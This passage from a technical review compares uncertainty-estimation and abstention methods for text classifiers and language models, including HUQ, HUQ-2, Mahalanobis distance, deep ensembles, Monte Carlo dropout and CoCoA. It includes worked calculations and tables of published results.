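HUQ's tuned weights also tend to be near the middle. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' 2023 plots for ELECTRA with Mahalanobis distance, the chosen $\alpha$ is between 0.3 and 0.7 on seven of the eight datasets. The exception is Amazon, at 0.9, where distance is the much weaker signal. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default, provided a check on a few labelled examples first shows that neither signal is nearly useless.

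Heng and Soh add raw scores instead of ranks. They multiply the confidence score by a constant $\lambda$, and their simplest method is to choose $\lambda$ so that neither score dominates. For example, if the distance score typically varies by 400 units and the logit margin by 2, a $\lambda$ of 200 gives them equal influence. Their values ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 with Mahalanobis scores and from 0.05 to 10 with nearest-neighbour scores, so a constant that suits one distance or model can be useless for another. However, $\lambda$ doesn't have to be precise, since the combination of nearest neighbours and margin wasn't very sensitive to it for CLIP on ImageNet.

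Matching scales has the same weakness as equal ranks, because how widely a score varies says nothing about how well it predicts mistakes.

### A weight that varies with the input

SIRC and Hybrid Back-Off change the balance between signals from one input to the next using fixed formulas. HUQ-2 does so with two tuned constants, $\alpha$ and $c$. With $r_E$ and $r_A$ for the distance and softmax ranks as shares of the reference set, its score is proportional to

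$$U(x) = (1-\alpha)\,r_E^2\Big(1-\frac{r_A}{c}\Big) + \alpha\,r_A^2\Big(1-\frac{r_E}{c}\Big)$$

Squaring makes a strong warning count for more than two moderate ones. The factors in brackets reduce each signal's contribution as the other signal rises. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, an input with ranks of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.38, while one with 0.55 on both scores 0.22. A plain average would give both inputs 0.55.

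Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced this formula in 2025 partly because the original HUQ could rank a familiar but ambiguous input above an unfamiliar one near a class boundary. Their results don't show a clear benefit. When scored on the first half of the curve, across eight medical datasets and three density scores, HUQ-2 did better than HUQ in 13 of the 24 comparisons, worse in 9 and the same in 2. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

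### The sweep on ToxiGen

HUQ's grid search chose a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$, which was very close to the best value on the ToxiGen test set. Vazhentsev and colleagues checked this by varying $\alpha$ on the test set while keeping HUQ's other settings fixed. At 0.5, HUQ's AURC was 10.6% lower than that of Mahalanobis distance and 9.6% lower than that of softmax uncertainty.

The plot seems to show only one trained model, in which distance is the weaker signal. Averaged over five training runs, however, distance was the stronger one (66.2 against 71.0). Retraining the same classifier on the same data can therefore change the best weight. The researchers search for the weight separately in each run. Their plots for other settings, which appear to come from other runs, show chosen weights of 0.5 to 0.7 on SST-5 and 0.7 to 1.0 on ImplicitHate.

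Some of this variation is probably noise, because the classifier may make few mistakes on a validation set. ToxiGen's validation set had about 1,800 texts, on which a classifier with 86% accuracy makes about 250 mistakes. On ParaDetox, where accuracy was 97%, the search chose among 165 settings using fewer than 50 mistakes.

The search can fail altogether on very small datasets. On the anxiety dataset, Vazhentsev and colleagues report scores of −0.29 for softmax uncertainty, 0.11 for Mahalanobis distance and −0.17 for HUQ, although HUQ would have come close to the distance score with a weight of zero on softmax. The error bars are about 0.2, so this example illustrates the failure but doesn't measure its size precisely.

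### Validation data without shifted inputs

HUQ's validation set is 20% of the training set, so it contains no shifted inputs. ToxiGen was an easy test of the weight search because its training texts cover the same regions of the embedding space as its test texts. On ImplicitHate, where they don't, the search selected a weight of 0.7 in the plotted run, but the best weight on the test set was at one end of the range.

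Embedding distance is least useful on familiar posts, so a platform that tunes the weight on those posts will underestimate its value elsewhere. In the earlier calculation with error rates of 10% and 40%, a grid search on familiar inputs would give all the weight to confidence. If half of the inputs later came from a new source, confidence alone would have an error AUROC of 0.65, while the best combination would reach 0.77.

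The opposite error can also occur, because settings tuned on one task can rely on distances that mislead on another, as the results on language models showed. A good validation score is therefore evidence only about inputs like the validation data. An operator who expects new slang or a new group of users needs a weight tested on some shift in the inputs, even if it differs from the one that eventually occurs.

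### Training on one shift to prepare for another

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues used their random forest to test whether examples of a known shift help a model abstain under an unknown one. They trained the forest on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of five other datasets, with another 800 for tuning. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from another of the five, and averaged the results over all 20 pairings of known and unknown datasets.

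| Method | Used known shifted questions? | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | No | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top-class probability, model retrained | Yes | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Forest trained on SQuAD alone | No | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Forest trained on both | Yes | 56.1% | 29.4% |

At 80% accuracy, a forest trained without shifted questions gained 5.5 points of coverage over top-class probability. Adding the known shifted questions to its training data raised the gain to 7.9 points. Those questions were more useful for training the forest than for retraining the question-answering model.

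The model's five highest probabilities contributed more to the random forest's performance than the passage and answer lengths. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6% when all five were removed, but only to 55.5% when just the highest was removed, because the other four carry much of the same information. Kamath and colleagues also tried question length and word overlap between question and passage, but neither helped. They suspect that such features mean different things in different datasets. A long SQuAD question gives the model more words to match with the passage, whereas a long HotpotQA question may require it to combine several facts.

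Embedding distance could have the same problem. Chats with a large distance tended to get bad summaries, but the English-French translator did better on some distant news articles than on familiar sentences. A model trained on only one of these shifts would learn the wrong weight for the other.

The forest beat top-class probability in all 20 pairings, and its gains were larger when the known and unknown datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web page snippets, helped each other, but no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA. If an operator can get labelled examples of the exact shift the system will face, retraining the model on them is better than training a forest on them. The retrained model's own probability had an AURC of 16.4%, compared with 17.9% for the forest.

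The weights of a trained combination can also partly reflect errors in how answers were graded. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident answers that had been graded wrong in a test where NewsQA was the known dataset and TriviaQA the unknown one. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or marked a slightly different span of text.

### Later evidence on trained weights

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, tried similar forests on 17 datasets for question answering, finding duplicate sentences, and judging whether one sentence implies another. No method they tested beat top-class probability consistently and by a considerable margin on familiar, shifted and adversarial inputs. On adversarial versions of the implication task, calibration of this kind made AURC 1.27 points worse.

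Varshney and colleagues' result shows how narrow the benefit is, but it doesn't refute Kamath and colleagues' earlier one. Varshney and colleagues trained their forests on familiar data only, and they seem to have scored each shifted dataset separately. Kamath and colleagues' forest also had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source.

It also shows that a trained model can learn patterns a fixed rule can't, such as how accuracy varies with the predicted label. On one dialogue dataset, the classifier was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence implied the other, but only 76% of the time when it predicted "neutral". The forests used the predicted label as a feature, and they improved on top-class probability more on this dataset than on any other. A BERT model that read the full text to predict mistakes did worse than top-class probability on nearly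 every dataset.

In their 2025 work on token-level distances, Vazhentsev and colleagues directly compared trained and rank-based weights. They ranked six trained scores for Llama 3.1 8B on familiar tasks, with 1 as the best rank.

| Distance used | Distances only | Regression with sequence probability | HUQ with sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.75 | 2.50 | 4.56 |
| Relative | 3.69 | 2.56 | 2.94 |

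The regression had the better average, but both methods sometimes failed badly with the plain distance. On SciQ, the regression had a PRR of 0.18, compared with 0.39 for the distances alone and 0.58 for both sequence probability alone and HUQ. On XSum summaries graded with AlignScore, HUQ scored −0.12, which was close to sequence probability's score and well below the 0.06 for the distances alone. The regression scored 0.09.

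HUQ's settings were tuned on the same graded answers that trained the regression inside it, which can make that regression look better than it is. Tuning on a separate set of answers would avoid this. In the leave-one-out test, the regression's performance dropped much more than HUQ's on new tasks, so the extra flexibility of trained weights seems worth having mainly when the inputs are unlikely to change.

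### Reference sets and covariance estimates

The effect of a given weight depends on the reference set. When the spam attack halved the distance ranks of ordinary posts, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 had the same effect on them as an $\alpha$ of 0.67 would have had before. If the operator replaces the reference set, the weight needs tuning again.

Using the same posts to fit the covariance and to rank new posts causes a less obvious problem. The fitted covariance matches the accidents of its own sample, so new posts look farther away than the posts it was fitted on, even if they come from the same distribution. For Gaussian embeddings with $d$ dimensions and $n$ fitting posts from one class, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a new post is

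$$\frac{d\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)}$$

The table gives this average for BERT's 768 dimensions.

| Posts used for fitting | Average for those posts | Average for new familiar posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 767 | 3,339 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 832 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 774 |

Even with 10,000 fitting posts, an average new post would lie farther out than about 95% of them. Most ordinary posts would then have distance ranks near the maximum, and distance would hardly affect their order. HUQ's region of familiar inputs, whose boundary is a percentile of the training distances, would contain very few new posts. Ranking against posts not used in the fit removes the bias, but the covariance estimate is still noisy. With 768 posts or fewer, the covariance matrix has no inverse.

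Small samples also explain why Heng and Soh's combination of Mahalanobis difference and margin did badly with 1% of ImageNet's labelled images. With 10%, it did almost as well as with all of them (a normalised AURC of 0.202 against 0.197), but with 0.1%, roughly one image per class, they couldn't compute it. The nearest-neighbour combination still scored 0.245 with 0.1%, about the same as the margin alone. Changing the distance score can therefore matter more than tuning the weight when examples are scarce.

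### Thresholds that drift

A threshold that gives the right coverage and accuracy on one mix of inputs can give very different results on another. Kamath and colleagues report enough detail to estimate by how much. At the threshold for 80% accuracy on an even mix, top-class probability answered about 59% of SQuAD questions, with 92% accuracy, and 37% of shifted ones, with 58% accuracy. The forest answered 76% and 36%, with accuracies of 89% and 60%. If those rates stay the same while the mix changes, the results are:

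| Shifted share | Top-class probability: coverage | Accuracy | Forest: coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| 50% | 48% | 79% | 56% | 80% |
| 90% | 39% | 63% | 40% | 65% |

(The middle row isn't exactly 80% for both because the inputs to the calculation are averages over 20 pairings.)

The forest gives the better score at an even mix, but its accuracy drifts almost as much. The fall in coverage is a useful warning because an operator can see it without any labels. Resetting the threshold to restore the old coverage would make matters worse, because the system would answer even more of the shifted questions. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent the drift in accuracy unless the operator corrects it for the new mix. The operator needs a fresh sample of marked answers.

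### When both signals are wrong

Tuning the weight in a weighted rank sum can only reorder pairs of answers on which the two signals disagree. If a mistake looks safer than a correct answer on both signals, it ranks as safer whatever the weight. This can happen when the classifier confidently mislabels a familiar post but correctly labels an unusual one with low confidence.

A regression could in principle give a signal a negative weight. This would help if high confidence went with mistakes throughout a dataset, as it seemed to in the small anxiety study, but the regression would need enough labelled examples to show that the reversal was real. For isolated confident mistakes, an operator needs a third source of information, such as a moderator's check of a random sample of accepted posts. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested, including their own hybrids,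 can guarantee high uncertainty on a wrong prediction.

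## Does a one-pass hybrid match ensembles and repeated sampling?

When a classifier confidently mislabels a post similar to its training data, neither its confidence nor its embedding of the post signals the error, but a second classifier might label the post differently. Ensembles and repeated sampling measure this kind of disagreement. They are the main alternatives to hybrids like HUQ, but they take much more compute, since HUQ needs only one run of one network.

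### What disagreement measures

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, often five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. If they all start from the same pre-trained BERT, the networks differ mainly in their new output layers and the order of their training examples, but this is often enough to make their predictions differ on doubtful posts.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If it stays on afterwards, each run on the same text gives slightly different probabilities. In their 2025 medical study, Vazhentsev and colleagues ran each text 20 times. They kept every dropout layer active because, in earlier work, the method beat softmax uncertainty only when all of them were on.

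Write $p_t^c$ for the probability that run $t$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p^c$ for its average over $T$ runs. The study compares three scores:

$$U_{\text{avg}} = 1-\max_c \bar p^c, \qquad U_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t^c-\bar p^c)^2, \qquad U_{\text{BALD}} = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

The first measure is softmax uncertainty after averaging, and the second is the variance between runs. The third, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), estimates mutual information, which distinguishes missing knowledge from ambiguity. The table shows all three measures for three invented posts and four runs.

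| Probability of "toxic" in the four runs | Averaged probability | Variance | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The first post is ambiguous, and every run scores it as ambiguous. Variance and BALD give it the same score as the third post, which is clear. The averaged probability flags both the ambiguous post and the one whose scores differ between runs, so it already covers two kinds of uncertainty, as HUQ is designed to do with distance and softmax.

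An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and inference of one. Dropout needs no extra training or memory, but 20 runs take about 20 times the computation of one. HUQ needs one network, one run, a stored set of class centres and covariances, and labelled validation data for tuning.

### HUQ against five networks

Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) compared HUQ with five-model ensembles on the same eight datasets. The ensemble usually ranked first and HUQ second. HUQ ranked first on ParaDetox, 20 Newsgroups and SST-5. On ImplicitHate and Amazon, only the ensemble clearly beat softmax uncertainty.

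The researchers tested HUQ with three density scores, which gave it three chances at the best result, but an operator would have to pick one score beforehand. The ensemble's lead, however, may come partly from accuracy, because averaging several networks usually removes some mistakes, and AURC improves with fewer mistakes as well as with better ranking. This could matter most on ImplicitHate and Amazon, where a single ELECTRA model classifies only 71% and 74% of texts correctly.

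The paper puts HUQ's extra inference time at under 5%, compared with 400% for the ensemble. Its table of running times gives a slightly higher figure:

| Dataset | Softmax | HUQ with Mahalanobis distance | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 2.9 s | 3.0 s | 14.3 s |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18.6 s | 22.1 s | 92.9 s |
| All eight together | 181 s | 193 s | 906 s |

HUQ's overhead was about 7% overall and 19% on 20 Newsgroups, presumably because it computes a distance to each of 20 class centres there. Even the 19% is tiny compared with the ensemble's overhead.

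SelectiveNet, another one-pass method, did badly on text. It trains a second output that decides whether to answer, and it needs a separately trained model for each coverage level. At 80% coverage on ToxiGen, it averaged 134 mistakes among the inputs it answered, compared with 86 for softmax uncertainty with an ordinary classifier. It also did worse on ParaDetox and 20 Newsgroups. A one-pass method that works on images, as SelectiveNet had, may fail on text.

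### Medical records

The 2025 study by Vazhentsev and colleagues, which introduced HUQ-2, used dropout instead of ensembles. It includes three large tasks: predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, choosing one of 363 diagnoses for an outpatient visit, and assigning any number of the 50 most common diagnostic codes to a hospital record. For the first two tasks, the table gives normalised AURC over the first half of the abstention curve. For the codes, it gives the equivalent measure for F1.

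| Score | Deaths in hospital | Outpatient diagnoses | Medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax uncertainty | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Dropout, averaged probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Dropout, variance | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Dropout, BALD | 0.49 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| HUQ, robust density estimation | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| HUQ-2, robust density estimation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| HUQ-2, Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

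In predicting deaths in hospital, dropout beats HUQ-2 by 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for each over five training runs. HUQ does better when the metric covers the whole curve. Small gaps in this column are also suspect, because entropy and softmax uncertainty must rank patients identically when there are two classes, yet the study reports −0.27 for entropy and 0.38 for softmax. Either one of the scores is wrong, or the classifier's output wasn't an ordinary two-class softmax.

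HUQ's lead on outpatient diagnoses was measured with only one trained model, because training on the dataset's nine million records took a lot of computation. HUQ and averaged dropout performed about equally until the system abstained on 30% of visits, after which HUQ was better. Variance and BALD, the two pure measures of disagreement, did worse than softmax uncertainty. This fits the three invented posts, because with 363 possible diagnoses many notes are probably ambiguous, and variance and BALD do not capture ambiguity when the runs agree on it.

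All three dropout scores did worse than random abstention on the medical codes. The result for averaged dropout is odd because it applies the same formula as softmax uncertainty to an average of 20 runs, yet it got −0.23 where softmax uncertainty got 0.25. Dropout may have badly disturbed this model's probabilities, or something may have gone wrong in the computation, so it would be rash to conclude that dropout is useless whenever a record can have several labels.

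Withholding the 10% least certain code decisions raised F1 well above what any method that rejected whole records achieved, but F1 dropped sharply when more were withheld. Tuning HUQ for this task led to settings that gave the same curve as the plain probability, so distance contributed nothing.

HUQ's results also depend on the choice of density score. Robust density estimation was best on outpatient diagnoses, and Mahalanobis distance was best on codes. HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis distance did no better than softmax uncertainty on the outpatient visits.

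The study's five mental-health datasets are too small to settle the question, with only 190 to 557 texts each. On essays by people with and without depression, HUQ with robust density estimation scored 0.57, softmax uncertainty 0.53 and averaged dropout 0.43, but the standard deviation for averaged dropout was 0.28. On letters used to detect anxiety, dropout variance scored 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.34.

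### Simple and complex sentences in several languages

Khallaf and Sharoff studied simple and complex sentences and concluded that dropout was the most consistent method across languages and under domain shift. However, when discussing the individual scores, they call Mahalanobis distance the most reliable. Their results support preferring dropout on shifted text but give little support for preferring it on familiar text.

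Here is normalised AURC (higher is better) for four languages, when the test sentences come from the same collection as the training sentences. The isolation forest is an older outlier detector that cuts up the embedding space at random and treats an input as unusual if a few cuts are enough to isolate it.

| Score | Arabic | English | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax uncertainty | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
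| Dropout, averaged probability | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| HUQ (weighted rank sum) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Isolation forest | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

HUQ beat dropout in all four languages, but the differences are uncertain. Dropout's standard deviation over the five folds reached 0.38, and paired tests found no significant difference between dropout and the isolation forest in Arabic, English or French. At the low abstention rates an operator would use, HUQ and dropout were about equal. In Arabic, abstaining on 5% of sentences raised macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) by 1.6 points with HUQ and 1.7 with dropout. In French, it raised macro F1 by 2.0 points with HUQ and 1.7 with dropout.

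Normalised AURC correlated fairly well with error AUROC in this study, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.80 depending on the language. But its correlation with F1 after abstaining on 5% of sentences ranged from −0.09 in English to 0.33 in Arabic. A score that does well over the whole curve may therefore be no better than average for a system that can withhold only a few answers.

The disagreement between raw and normalised AURC looks like a labelling mistake. The study labels lower raw AURC as better, which would make HUQ worse than softmax uncertainty in English (0.94 against 0.92) and French (0.95 against 0.91). But HUQ's normalised AURC is much better in both languages, and normalising should only rescale the raw figure. A classifier that is right on 89% of sentences also can't have an average selective risk near 0.9. The raw figures look more like average accuracies, for which higher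 is better, but that doesn't explain why the isolation forest has the lowest raw figure in English and the best normalised one.

The results differ on text from new sources. Khallaf and Sharoff tested the classifier on encyclopedia articles, paired with versions for children, and on simplified Spanish news from the Simplext collection. The next table gives the change in macro F1, in percentage points, after abstaining on 15% of the sentences.

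| Test text | Softmax | Dropout, averaged probability | Mahalanobis distance | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| English encyclopedias | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| French encyclopedias | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Spanish news (Simplext) | −0.2 | 2.8 | −3.1 | −2.3 |

Dropout beats HUQ on every row, and plain softmax uncertainty beats HUQ on every row except Catalan. The news results are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 6 points or more for most of these scores, but the pattern holds without them. On the English encyclopedias, 53% of the sentences that dropout withheld were mistakes, compared with 40% for HUQ and about 27% for random abstention.

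This result weakens the case for adding distance mainly as protection against shift. But it agrees with the earlier calculation about test mixes, because each of these tests contains only shifted sentences, and dropout can be useful without familiar sentences in the mix.

Dropout took 21.1 seconds per fold, HUQ 5.8 and softmax 1.6. HUQ's overhead over softmax was therefore about 260%, far above the few per cent reported in the 2023 paper. The isolation forest also needs embeddings but took 1.35 seconds, less than softmax. The timings probably don't all include computing the embeddings, so they reflect this implementation more than the methods.

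### Agreement between sampled answers

A text generator offers another source of disagreement, because an operator can ask it the same question several times. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, join this signal to the model's own confidence. Their hybrid uses no embedding distance. For an answer $y$ and $M$ further sampled answers $y_1,\dots,y_M$, the uncertainty is

$$U(y) = u(y)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1-g(y,y_i)\big)$$

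Here $u$ is a confidence-based score, such as the negative logarithm of the sequence probability, and $g$ is a separate language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how similar two answers are. Suppose an answer has a sequence probability of 0.2, so that $u = 1.61$. If the samples are mostly paraphrases of it, with an average similarity of 0.9, the combined score is 1.61 × 0.1 = 0.16. If the average similarity is only 0.3, the combined score rises to 1.61 × 0.7 = 1.13. Sampling helps because it can reveal, as in the first case, that an answer has a low probability merely because there are many ways to word it.

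The published version of *CoCoA* connects the method to minimum Bayes risk, the principle of choosing the output with the lowest expected loss. The average dissimilarity estimates how far the answer would be from the truth if the truth were a random draw from the model's answers.

Most earlier hybrids of this kind, such as semantic entropy, average over all the sampled answers, so they measure how uncertain the model is about the question. The operator, however, must decide whether to release a particular answer. The table gives PRR for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one news summarization dataset. PRR is calculated over abstention rates up to 50%.

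| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement with the released answer | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Sum of the first two | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Product of the first two | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The product of the confidence score and disagreement beat either one alone on all three tasks, by a wide margin in translation but barely in question answering. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three tasks and three confidence scores, the product beat the confidence score alone in all 27 comparisons. These results are averages over datasets, though, and on the question sets CoQA and TriviaQA, disagreement alone did slightly better than the product for Llama.

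Vashurin and colleagues say that the sum does worse because it underemphasises the interaction between the two signals. A simpler explanation is that the signals have different scales. The negative log-probability of a long output can be 20 or more, while disagreement can't exceed 1, so the sum ranks answers almost as sequence probability does, and their results in the table are nearly identical. Perplexity has a much smaller range because it averages over tokens. When the sum used perplexity, it did about as well as the product (0.46 against 0.45 on questions, and 0.47 against 0.48 in translation). Multiplication also avoids the need to choose a weight, because rescaling either factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

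The product is zero whenever all the samples match the released answer, however improbable that answer is, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistake will look safe. Sampling-based scores in general rely on the assumption that agreement can stand in for confidence, which Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) formalise and examine in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes to catch repeated mistakes by asking several language models of similar size and adding the disagreement between them to the disagreement within each one. This amounts to an ensemble of language models and requires a similar amount of computation.

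Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* that, for short answers, random sampling often produces duplicates when the model strongly prefers one answer, and that the resulting scores vary considerably from run to run. A system could therefore answer a question in one run and abstain on it in the next. Their method replaces random sampling with beam search, which keeps track of several of the most probable outputs.

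These figures can't be compared fairly with those for the token-distance hybrids. On summaries from the XSum dataset, sequence probability scored 0.33 here and −0.13 in the token-distance experiments, although both used a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the set-ups must differ in important ways. Token distances take little compute but need graded answers from similar tasks. Measuring agreement avoids the need for graded answers, but the model has to generate extra samples for every question. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that CoCoA may require too much compute where users need a quick response.

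### Would distance improve an ensemble?

Both HUQ studies treat repeated runs and distance as alternatives, but an operator could also combine them. HUQ accepts any confidence score, so an ensemble's averaged probability could replace the softmax probability. The embeddings are already available, so calculating the distance would add little computation.

Post B from the toy example shows what distance might contribute. The log-odds in favour of "neutral" at a point $(x, y)$ were $8-2x$, regardless of $y$. Suppose the members of an ensemble learn slightly tilted boundaries, so that their log-odds are $8-2x+ty$, with $t$ between −0.5 and 0.5. At B, which is at (0, 4), the log-odds range from 6 to 10, and every member gives "neutral" a probability above 0.99. The ensemble therefore accepts the label, although the distance score flags the post. At (0, 40), the log-odds range from −12 to 28, and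 the members confidently disagree. An ensemble can therefore detect an unfamiliar input, but only if the input is far enough out for the members' boundaries to diverge.

A translation study supports the same conclusion, since most ensemble scores failed to detect French input to the English-German translator, but the study didn't test abstention.

On images, adding embedding distance to an ensemble probably helps little. Kotelevskii and colleagues' joint ranking, which merged Mahalanobis distance with scores from groups of networks, didn't beat the best of those scores, but distance was a very weak signal there. Rabanser and Papernot provide stronger evidence. They checked for unused information in the embedding and found that, on familiar images, it added hardly anything to the average of five classifiers. An operator who already runs an ensemble should therefore test whether distance helps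 on shifted inputs, since a test on familiar ones would probably show no benefit.
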